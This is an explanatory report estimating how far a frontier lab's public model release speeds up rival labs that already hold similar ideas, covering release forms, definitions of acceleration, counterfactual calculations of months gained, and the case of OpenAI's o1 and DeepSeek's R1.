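# How much a public AI model release speeds up rival labs that already have similar ideas

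## What a model release gives to other labs

When an AI company releases a new model, its competitors can try it, measure it and copy parts of it, which may speed up some of them. How much it speeds them up matters to companies deciding what to release and when, and to anyone with a stake in how quickly AI improves. The effect is hard to estimate because competing companies tend to work on the same ideas at the same time. If a company releases a product in June that looks like a copy of a competitor's March product, it may already have had its own version half finished in March.

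This report concerns frontier labs, which are developers that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer that makes a model publicly available is the releasing lab, and any other developer whose progress the release may speed up is a rival lab. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by a large international group of experts. Spending also varies widely among labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

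### How labs make a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. The lab sets these numbers by training the model in two main stages.

In pre-training, the lab runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of general information but is not yet much use as a product.

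Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the lab sets tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or coding problems, and rewards correct answers. Labs also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. These models are called reasoning models, and they do much better on hard problems.

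How soon a rival can use an idea depends on the stage of training it applies to. A lab gains little from a new pre-training idea until it can start another run, which takes weeks or months. It can apply a post-training idea to a base model it already has. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 a growing share of improvement has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A lab can also save some of the effort through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

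### Internal models and released models

Labs use their models well before the public hears of them. Until a model is released, it is called an internal model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months as internal models while their developers test and refine them. Safety testing is one reason for the delay. Another is that once a model can do some of the work of a software engineer or a researcher, selling access to it also gives competitors a tool that could speed up their own research.

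Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, on 7 April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the card, the company had been using an early version internally since 24 February. Dating the capability from the April publication therefore places it about six weeks too late.

The ideas behind a model can be much older than the model. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing results on reasoning models in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so for more than a year the company had good evidence that the approach worked while outsiders had no product to examine. There is no reason to think OpenAI is the only lab with unreleased results like these, and a rival that appears to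 follow a release may have begun building on its own some time before.

### Forms of release

A lab can release a model in several ways. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with seven steps. Both scales order releases by what a user may do with the model. To assess what a rival lab gains, it is more useful to separate four things that a release can expose: the capability's existence, the model's outputs, its parameters, and the recipe its developer used to make it.

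| Form of release | Capability exists | Outputs | Parameters | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement without access | Yes | A few samples of the lab's choosing | No | Usually not |
| Restricted access | Yes | To approved users | No | Usually not |
| Public app | Yes | To anyone, through the lab's own product | No | Usually not |
| Public programming interface | Yes | To paying developers, in bulk | No | Usually not |
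| Open weights | Yes | To anyone, on their own machines | Yes | In part |
| Published paper alone | Yes | Examples in the paper | No | As much as the paper discloses |

An announcement can reveal a capability that nobody outside the lab can use. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and AI Frontiers noted that August that the public would wait months for it. Rivals learned immediately that such a model was possible. With restricted access, a lab also lets selected users use the model. Anthropic chose this route for Mythos Preview, its first model to get a system card but no general release.

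When a lab releases a model through a public app or a programming interface (an API, through which other software sends requests to the model), rivals can collect many outputs to study or train on. The lab still decides which outputs to show. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it showed users the model's answers but hid its chain of thought, the raw reasoning that rivals would most have liked to train on. Pachocki says the main reason was safety, because OpenAI wanted to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and feared that pressure to make it presentable would spoil it for that purpose. A secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs.

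An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But most developers that publish weights withhold the training code and data, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open source". A rival that downloads such a model can see how it is built and what it does, but has to work out for itself much of how to train the next one.

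A lab can release a model's weights without explaining its method, or publish the method and keep the weights. The usual ranking from closed to open is therefore a poor guide to what a rival gains. A rival that has plenty of computing power but lacks one idea will gain more from three candid pages on method than from the weights, while a rival short of computing power may well prefer the weights.

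### Why the pace matters

People usually ask how much a release speeds up rivals because they think a few months matter. Safety research and legislation take time, and faster progress leaves less of it before the next, more capable model arrives. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The harms he has in mind include loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Pachocki wrote in the same month that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

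Amodei and Pachocki also describe the harm delay could do. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that estimate, more people die with every month of delay. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that somebody will need capable, well-behaved AI to secure computer systems and protect people against other AI.

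People disagree publicly about how much delay to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown. Lifland also worries about China's position, and would resume development if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. So it matters to both of them which rival a release speeds up.

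The value of a month's delay also depends on what people do with it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of labs that divide their effort between capability research and safety. It measures the value of delay by the change in cumulative hazard, roughly the total danger that builds up along the way. If waiting an extra month lowers that total by 0.01, the month is worth 1 percent in the model. The month is valuable because labs gain safety knowledge during it. Without that learning, waiting only adds another month of exposure to existing dangers.

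The same model estimates how much time extra effort saves. In its calibration, a lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent reaches the target capability after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the slower lab has more computing power by the time it gets to the later stages. At the model's full-speed setting, one more percentage point of research saves 0.11 months, or about three days. These results come from a calibrated model, and nobody has observed them in a real lab, but they suggest that a rival that reacts to a release only by working harder may gain less time than the commotion implies. The figures cover effort and not new information, so they don't show how much time a rival would gain by learning something from the release.

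### Two labs, three months apart

Suppose lab A releases a model with a striking new ability on 1 March, and lab B, which was already working on the same idea, releases a model that can do much the same on 1 June. The dates alone don't show that B took three months to catch up, or that A's release made B's model possible.

The dates fit that story, but they fit others equally well. Perhaps B finished training in February, spent the spring on testing, and had always planned to launch in June. In that case A's release did not speed B up at all. Or perhaps B's researchers had the idea but could not get the chips for it, and the large training run was due to start in the autumn, for a launch the following March. A's success then persuaded B's managers to start the run earlier, and B launched nine months sooner than planned. The gap between the two products is three months in both stories, so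 it does not show how much A's release sped B up. That depends on when B would have shipped if A had released nothing, which nobody can observe.

Epoch AI notes that a lab which understood a competitor's innovation on the day of release would still need a new training run. Epoch assumes this run would take three months, not counting the time needed to discover what works in practice. If B needed a run that long, starting in March would have left almost no time for experiments or testing before its 1 June launch, so B had probably started earlier. A release can still speed up a lab that has already started, because the lab can drop a dead end or get more chips once a competitor has shown that the innovation is possible.

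After OpenAI released o1, several labs brought out their own reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less computation. These labs may have imitated o1 or already had similar work nearly ready. Most likely both happened, in proportions that differed from lab to lab. Broader measurements of lag don't separate these causes either. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. This is a good measure of how far behind open-weight developers are, but it can't be used to tell how far behind they would have been if the closed labs had released less.

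Public release dates have become an even weaker guide because the labs' strongest models are no longer the public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from sources close to both companies that each has models far more powerful than any it has released. When lab A releases a new model, lab B may therefore already be using a better one internally. In that case, B's researchers learn nothing new from the release about what is possible. B's managers may still launch their own model earlier than planned, which will look to an outsider exactly like a lab catching up.

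## What counts as acceleration, and whether it lasts

People use "acceleration" to mean several different things, so a figure for it means little unless its author says which one it measures. Suppose lab A's release brought lab B's launch forward by nine months. The release may have accelerated AI as a whole by much less, because B's gain may be a one-off or another lab may already have had the same ability.

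The useful quantity for a release decision is marginal acceleration, which is how much sooner a stated level of capability arrives with the release than in the comparison case, where the release comes later or never happens. It equals T₀ − T₁, where T₁ is the arrival date with the release and T₀ is the arrival date in the comparison case. For a single rival, T₀ is its independent arrival date. Estimating the two dates first requires four choices.

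### A shift in dates or a change in rate

A release can move a lab's schedule forward once, or it can make the lab permanently faster. If B learns a trick that saves it a month, it reaches later levels a month sooner, unless something erodes the gain. If B becomes 10 percent faster, it is 1.2 months ahead of its old schedule after one year and 2.4 months ahead after two. After one year, an outsider would struggle to tell a one-time gain from a lasting one.

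Recent data on Anthropic show how hard it is to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff at the company for eleven weeks in 2026 to judge how far AI was speeding up its research, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR had rejected only a jump with no change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew the chart and found that the points also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. This is one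 person's replotting of a handful of points, but if each rate held for another year, the two readings would differ by about three months of progress at the old pace.

### One lab or the whole field

METR's speed-up figure fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, so one lab's figure can't represent the whole field. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

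The field reaches a level of capability when its fastest lab does. Suppose lab C would get there in 10 months and lab B in 14. If lab A's release lets B get there in 11 months, B gains three months, but the field still takes 10. If the release lets B get there in 8, B gains six months and the field gains two. Even when the field gains nothing, B's gain can matter a great deal to people who worry about which companies or countries have a capability.

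### The public frontier or the internal one

A lab can advance the public frontier, meaning the best models that anyone can use, without making any research progress. If it releases a model in March that it had planned for May, the public frontier reaches that level two months earlier, but the lab's internal models don't improve. The release date matters most for misuse by outsiders, while internal models matter more for the pace of research because labs use them to build the next ones.

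Outsiders can measure the public frontier fairly well but can hardly measure what labs have internally. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." It evidently believes that rivals could gain something from an outside evaluator's report, even without a new model release.

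### The past trend or the comparison case

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines acceleration precisely enough to test. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, acceleration is "dramatic" when three conditions are met. AI capabilities must improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI in research. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Finally, it must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling.

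Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example of a baseline year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in what the policy calls "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 9 × 9, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, because gains compound and the rates are therefore compared by their logarithms (log 18 divided by log 9).

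Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the difference. Some progress comes from growth in chips regardless, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. If computing power for experiments and research labour matter about equally to improving algorithms, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. For a wider range of speed-ups, from two to three times, Cotra estimates that labour would have to rise four- to ninefold, and perhaps tenfold once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

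The same arithmetic reduces the effect of a rival's extra effort. Suppose a rival responds to a release by increasing research labour by half. The square root of 1.5 is about 1.22, so algorithms improve about 22 percent faster. If chips and algorithms contribute equally, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress is only about 11 percent faster.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that the threshold isn't met if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them but other factors keep the overall pace flat or even make it fall. It reasoned that a flat trend is a reason to expect the pace to stay flat. That makes sense for a rule meant to catch the onset of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster.

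A bend in a rival's trend line would be the wrong test of whether a release sped the rival up. If a chip shortage was about to delay the rival by four months, and an idea revealed by the release saved it four months, the trend line would look straight even though the marginal acceleration was four months.

Crediting a release with every break in the trend is the opposite mistake. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently driven by reasoning models. But comparing recent progress with the past doesn't show how much OpenAI's release of o1 contributed to the acceleration.

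People disagree about whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, even with a written definition and access to internal data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has now met the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

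One problem is that the policy refers to "the pace of AI progress" without specifying whose. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is statistically indistinguishable from two, but its figure of 1.4 for all developers is well below two. If evaluators inside a lab can't settle whether its pace has doubled, nobody is likely to detect an effect of a few weeks from one competitor's release on the same kind of chart.

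### Turning months into capability

A month's acceleration is hard to interpret without knowing how fast models improve. One way to measure that improvement is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. METR predicts that a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes the expert two hours. The horizon measures the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

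*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time of public models' task length at about 3.6 months. At that rate, arriving *m* months sooner multiplies the task length available on a given date by 2^(*m*/3.6), which is about 1.21 for one month and 1.47 for two. A rival that gains one month would therefore have a model with a 12-hour horizon when it would otherwise have had one with a 10-hour horizon.

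The answer depends on the period used to fit the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days across all models in its data and 130.8 days for those since 2023.

| Doubling time | One month sooner | Two months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days (all models, January 2026) | 1.11 times | 1.24 times |
| 130.8 days (models since 2023, January 2026) | 1.18 times | 1.38 times |
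| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.21 times | 1.47 times |

All these figures depend on the assumption that a release moves the rival ahead along a steady exponential trend without changing the trend's slope. This requires the rival to improve at the pace of the best public models, which a lab short of chips may not manage, and to improve smoothly, when in practice a lab advances in jumps as it finishes each model. The slope was also measured over a period when labs kept releasing models. If releases speed everyone up, progress without them would be slower than the measured trend, and a month of it would bring a smaller gain in capability.

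The doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the value of one month between about 1.19 and 1.24. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

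It is less clear what a 1.21-fold increase in task length means in practice. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks behind the original trend are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. Models do worse on work that needs more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were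 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, and objects to all such scales for that reason. This is a good reason to state the effect of a release in months and use task length only as an illustration.

### Why an early gain might fade

If a release brings a rival's next model forward by three months, the model after that may or may not come three months early too. The best-known case for thinking that such gains mostly disappear is by Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Paul Christiano had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, and was answering critics who thought that this work, by making models more useful, had hastened dangerous ones. The reply relies on overhang, meaning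 progress that is possible but that nobody has yet made or noticed. Applied to holding back a release, it has four premises:

1. While developers hold back something that makes AI more useful, people go on underestimating what AI can do, and progress is slower for a time.
2. People find out anyway. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had exposed a gap between perception and reality which would have closed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.
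3. Once they find out, they catch up fast. Spending has stayed low in the meantime, so there is more room to raise it suddenly, and progress becomes more abrupt.
4. Most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to posing a real risk. Delay therefore adds time early, when it is worth less, and takes time away later, when it is worth more.

Christiano concludes that, on average, these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down. On this view, the world is safer if the first transformative AI system costs $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because scaling would have less room to speed up suddenly.

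The argument applies better to investors and customers than to a well-informed rival. A lab with its own unreleased version of a capability isn't underestimating that capability, so a competitor's silence creates little overhang there. The third premise also requires spare resources. Managers can change their minds quickly, but if chips and power are scarce, they may wait a year or more for the data centre, so some of the delay remains.

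A rival's gain from a release can shrink even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the release saves the rival a fixed amount of research work, worth one month at its present speed. If its computing power doubles every year regardless of the release, and its research speed doubles too, the same work would take half a month next year and about a week the year after. The rival's lead over where it would have been without the release shrinks by the same proportion. If its speed instead depends only on how good its models already are, it follows the path it would have taken anyway, but stays a full month ahead.

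One objection to Christiano is that the time gained by delay may be useful even if progress later catches up. In a footnote added later, Christiano defends the early work partly by arguing that people were doing little each week to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week did little harm. That defence weakens as more people work on the problem. The fourth premise also becomes an argument against release once systems are close to dangerous, because a release at that stage loses the weeks that Christiano considers most valuable.

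In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka raised a different objection, that ChatGPT had drawn a great deal of new money into AI and set Google and Microsoft racing. Christiano replied that much of the money would have come anyway, and that it made more sense to ask how much spending had been brought forward, and by how long. He was right to make that correction, and it led him to put the effect of ChatGPT at a matter of weeks. But money that arrives early can compound, because a data centre built a year sooner trains a model sooner, and the revenue from that model helps to pay for the next data centre. In that case the release has changed the growth of computing power, and the head start need not shrink. Habryka worried even more about the number of companies in the race, and a company that joins because of a release is unlikely to leave once the others have caught up.

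Gains could also compound if AI does AI research, because better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better AI (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. This loop alone doesn't lengthen a head start, because a lab that is one month ahead on a steepening curve stays one month ahead, even though each month brings more capability than the last. A release lengthens the head start only if it adds something lasting, such as chips the rival would not otherwise have bought.

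An estimate of how much a release speeds up a rival is more informative if it covers at least two levels of capability. If the rival reaches one level three months sooner than it would have without the release, but the next only one month sooner, the gain is fading and may be gone by the time the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

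## What would have happened anyway: the comparison case when rivals hold the same insight

A rival that already has an idea may reach the capability on its own, or it may learn the same thing from someone else's release a few months later. Either way, a release saves the rival less time than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests, and a short calculation can estimate the difference.

### Calculating the months gained

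Let R be the date of the release, with all times in months. L is the rival's absorption time, the time it needs to turn what the release reveals into a working capability of its own. D is the rival's independent arrival date, when it would have that capability without learning from anyone's release. S is the date of the next release that would reveal the same thing, which could be another lab's model or the same lab's model after a delay.

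With the release, the rival arrives at D or R + L, whichever is earlier. Without it, the rival arrives at D or S + L, whichever is earlier. The difference is the marginal acceleration:

Months gained = min(D, S + L) − min(D, R + L)

This is again T₀ − T₁, but T₀ may now differ from the independent arrival date, because the rival in the comparison case can still learn from the next release.

In a hypothetical case, the release happens at month 0, the rival needs three months to absorb it, and the next release would come at month 4. Outsiders don't know how far along the rival is, so D has three possible values.

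| Independent arrival date (D) | Probability | Arrival without the release | Arrival with the release | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 0.5 | Month 2 | Month 2 | 0 |
| Month 5 | 0.3 | Month 5 | Month 3 | 2 |
| Month 12 | 0.2 | Month 7 | Month 3 | 4 |

The expected gain is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4 months. Ignoring the next release raises the estimate to 2.4 months, because the rival then appears to gain nine months instead of four in the slowest case. Replacing the three separate arrival dates with their average, 4.9 months, gives 1.9 months, which is also too high.

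The gain cannot exceed S − R, the time between the two releases, however far behind the rival is. If a lab is choosing between releasing a model now and releasing it two months later, S is at most 2, so releasing now can bring the rival forward by at most two months. With the probabilities above, the expected gain is one month.

S is easy to get wrong because it is the launch date in the comparison case, where lab A released nothing, so no one can observe it. Suppose lab C launches a similar model four months after A because A's success persuaded C's managers to fund it sooner. Without A's release, C would have launched later, so C's actual launch date is too early to use as S. Using it would understate the effect of A's release.

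### Why an informed rival can gain the most

Prior knowledge brings D forward, so a release can save the rival less time. Prior knowledge also shortens L, so the rival can more quickly use what it learns. The following example uses three imaginary labs to show how these effects combine, and omits S for simplicity.

| Rival lab | Independent arrival date (D) | Absorption time (L) | Months gained |
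|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Month 12 | 10 months | 2 |
| Informed | Month 5 | 1 month | 4 |
| Nearly finished | Month 1 | 1 month | 0 |

A release may speed up rivals that already have similar ideas, depending on how close they are to finishing their own model. A lab with the right people and software but no firm plan may gain the most, because it can start work the following week. A lab new to the idea would first spend most of a year hiring people and building software. A lab that has nearly finished gains nothing, because its own model would be ready by the time it had learned anything from the release.

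Economists call this ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term in its modern sense in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which argues that a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and commercially apply useful outside information depends largely on what the firm already knows. Research spending therefore produces new ideas and also makes a firm better at learning from its competitors. They warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail even to notice the developments it has missed. Their data came from American manufacturers, so it supports the general pattern but can't be used to estimate L for an AI lab.

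The few available figures for AI vary widely. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. The team knew only the outline of the design, and its version scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with about 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch also reports a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so an estimate based on launch dates would put the time Anthropic took to catch up at about five months.

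An error of that size matters. In the first example, shortening L from three months to one raises the expected gain from 1.4 months to 2.5.

### Degrees of holding an insight

A lab that "had the same idea" may have had anything from a line in a research proposal to a finished model. When it would have reached the same result on its own depends heavily on how far along it was.

| What the rival has | What it still needs | Evidence that could reveal it |
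|---|---|---|
| The idea | A reason to bet on it | Dated papers and talks |
| Belief that it will work at scale | A method that works | Staff accounts, and records of chips and people assigned to the project |
| A working recipe | A full-size training run | Dated experiments, usually on smaller models |
| A trained model | Testing and a launch | Training dates, and later disclosures about internal models |

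Many labs can have an idea for years without acting on it. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, which introduces an interview with three members of OpenAI's o1 team, describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning as a "holy grail" for many leading labs. (AlphaGo is the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players.) By that account, the general idea behind o1 was widely shared well before OpenAI released the model.

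Believing in the idea takes more than having it, because a lab that believes in it has to take chips and researchers away from something else. *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* recounts that even OpenAI had to divert "precious resources" to build o1. A lab that has the idea but doubts it might not build such a model on its own for a very long time, and a competitor's success can remove that doubt within hours. A release probably saves an informed rival the most time at this stage. Once a lab has a working recipe, a competitor's success mainly helps its researchers argue for a bigger training run. Once it has a trained model, a competitor's release can change only its launch date.

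All of this evidence has gaps. Labs publish selectively, so a missing paper is only weak evidence that a lab didn't have an idea. Hindsight can distort staff accounts, since people tend to remember having believed in projects that worked. Dated experiments are more reliable, but labs seldom show them to outsiders. The best evidence may also come too late to help with a decision. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's RLSlow project, for example, appeared about three years after the project's first convincing results.

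### Multiple discovery

Two groups often make the same discovery independently. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that this is the normal pattern in science. With Elinor Barber, Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of which had two independent discoverers. Researchers who share the same knowledge and tools tend to run into the same problems and solve them in similar ways. Frontier labs read the same papers, buy the same kinds of chips and hire from one another, so Merton's explanation fits them well.

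Merton also pointed out that the historical record undercounts these cases, because researchers often drop a project when someone else publishes first. The same happens with companies. If a lab cancels its own version after a competitor's launch and adopts the competitor's approach, outsiders see one inventor and one imitator, even if the cancelled project was a month from success.

Multiple discovery is good evidence that somebody else would have found an idea, but weaker evidence of when. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists independently rediscovered them more than thirty years later, around 1900. A lab that wants to know whether its release will save a rival two months or ten needs to know more than that others were likely to find the idea.

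### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are a recent test case because, soon after OpenAI released o1, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of how it built R1.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | OpenAI gets its first convincing results on reasoning models and keeps them internal |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek researchers publish GRPO, the training algorithm they later use for R1 |
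| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases o1-preview |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts R1-Lite-Preview online |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, built on the same base model as R1 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that large-scale reinforcement learning had improved the o1 model's chain of thought. Accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. On AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 percent, compared with 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not describe its rewards or training data, and it hid the raw reasoning. Rivals therefore got strong evidence that the approach worked but little information about how to reproduce it.

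Ten weeks later, DeepSeek (2024) reported that R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview on AIME and on MATH, another mathematics benchmark. R1 followed a little over four months after o1. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* calls it "a surprisingly fast o1 replication" and notes that another Chinese reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, came out the same day.

These dates can't establish whether R1 was a replication. In the formula, the 4.3 months between o1 and R1 is the smaller of D and L. If DeepSeek would have finished at month 4.3 anyway, it gained nothing from o1. If 4.3 months was its absorption time, it gained anywhere from nothing to the full wait until the next revealing release. Only evidence from inside DeepSeek can distinguish the two cases.

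*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training DeepSeek's V3 base model by rewarding correct final answers, without giving it human-written reasoning to imitate. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek's own algorithm, GRPO, reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1 was released, which shows that the company was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning.

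Guo and colleagues also describe failed attempts. Their first experiments, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. They had more success with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. They also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and a form of tree search inspired by AlphaGo, but neither worked well enough to keep. All this would be hard to fit into the 130 days between o1 and R1, so some of the work was probably done before o1's release, though Guo and colleagues don't date these attempts.

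One passage describes a successful experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024, "prior to the launch of the first reasoning model". The phrase could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out, or only that the small model was older than o1. The second reading better fits the experiment's stated purpose, which was to make sure the small model had never seen a reasoning model's output. At least some of the testing came after o1's release, because the reported results include a contest held in February 2025. Training raised the small model's score on AIME 2024 to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version. So the method works without any text from o1, but the experiment doesn't establish that DeepSeek was committed to the method before September 2024.

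A separate dispute is whether DeepSeek trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought it had. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denied to the journal *Nature*'s referees that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but thought that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed the training method was probably good enough without it. Those attempts are better evidence than the denial because they don't depend on DeepSeek's word.

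DeepSeek's base model is harder to call independent of OpenAI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train it included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they say they did not add such text on purpose. This could matter because reinforcement learning needs a model that already finds the right answer some of the time. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that training can move a correct answer from somewhere among the model's top 15 guesses to first place. If OpenAI's text made the base model's guesses better, then OpenAI contributed to R1. Most of that contribution probably came from ChatGPT and its successors, whose answers had been spreading across the web for nearly two years before o1. An estimate of o1's effect therefore has to use a comparison case in which those earlier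 models were still released.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. Chen knew OpenAI's unpublished methods and could recognise them in DeepSeek's R1 paper. But he had no obvious way of knowing when DeepSeek found them, and "independently" could mean only that DeepSeek worked out the details itself after o1 had shown that they were worth looking for.

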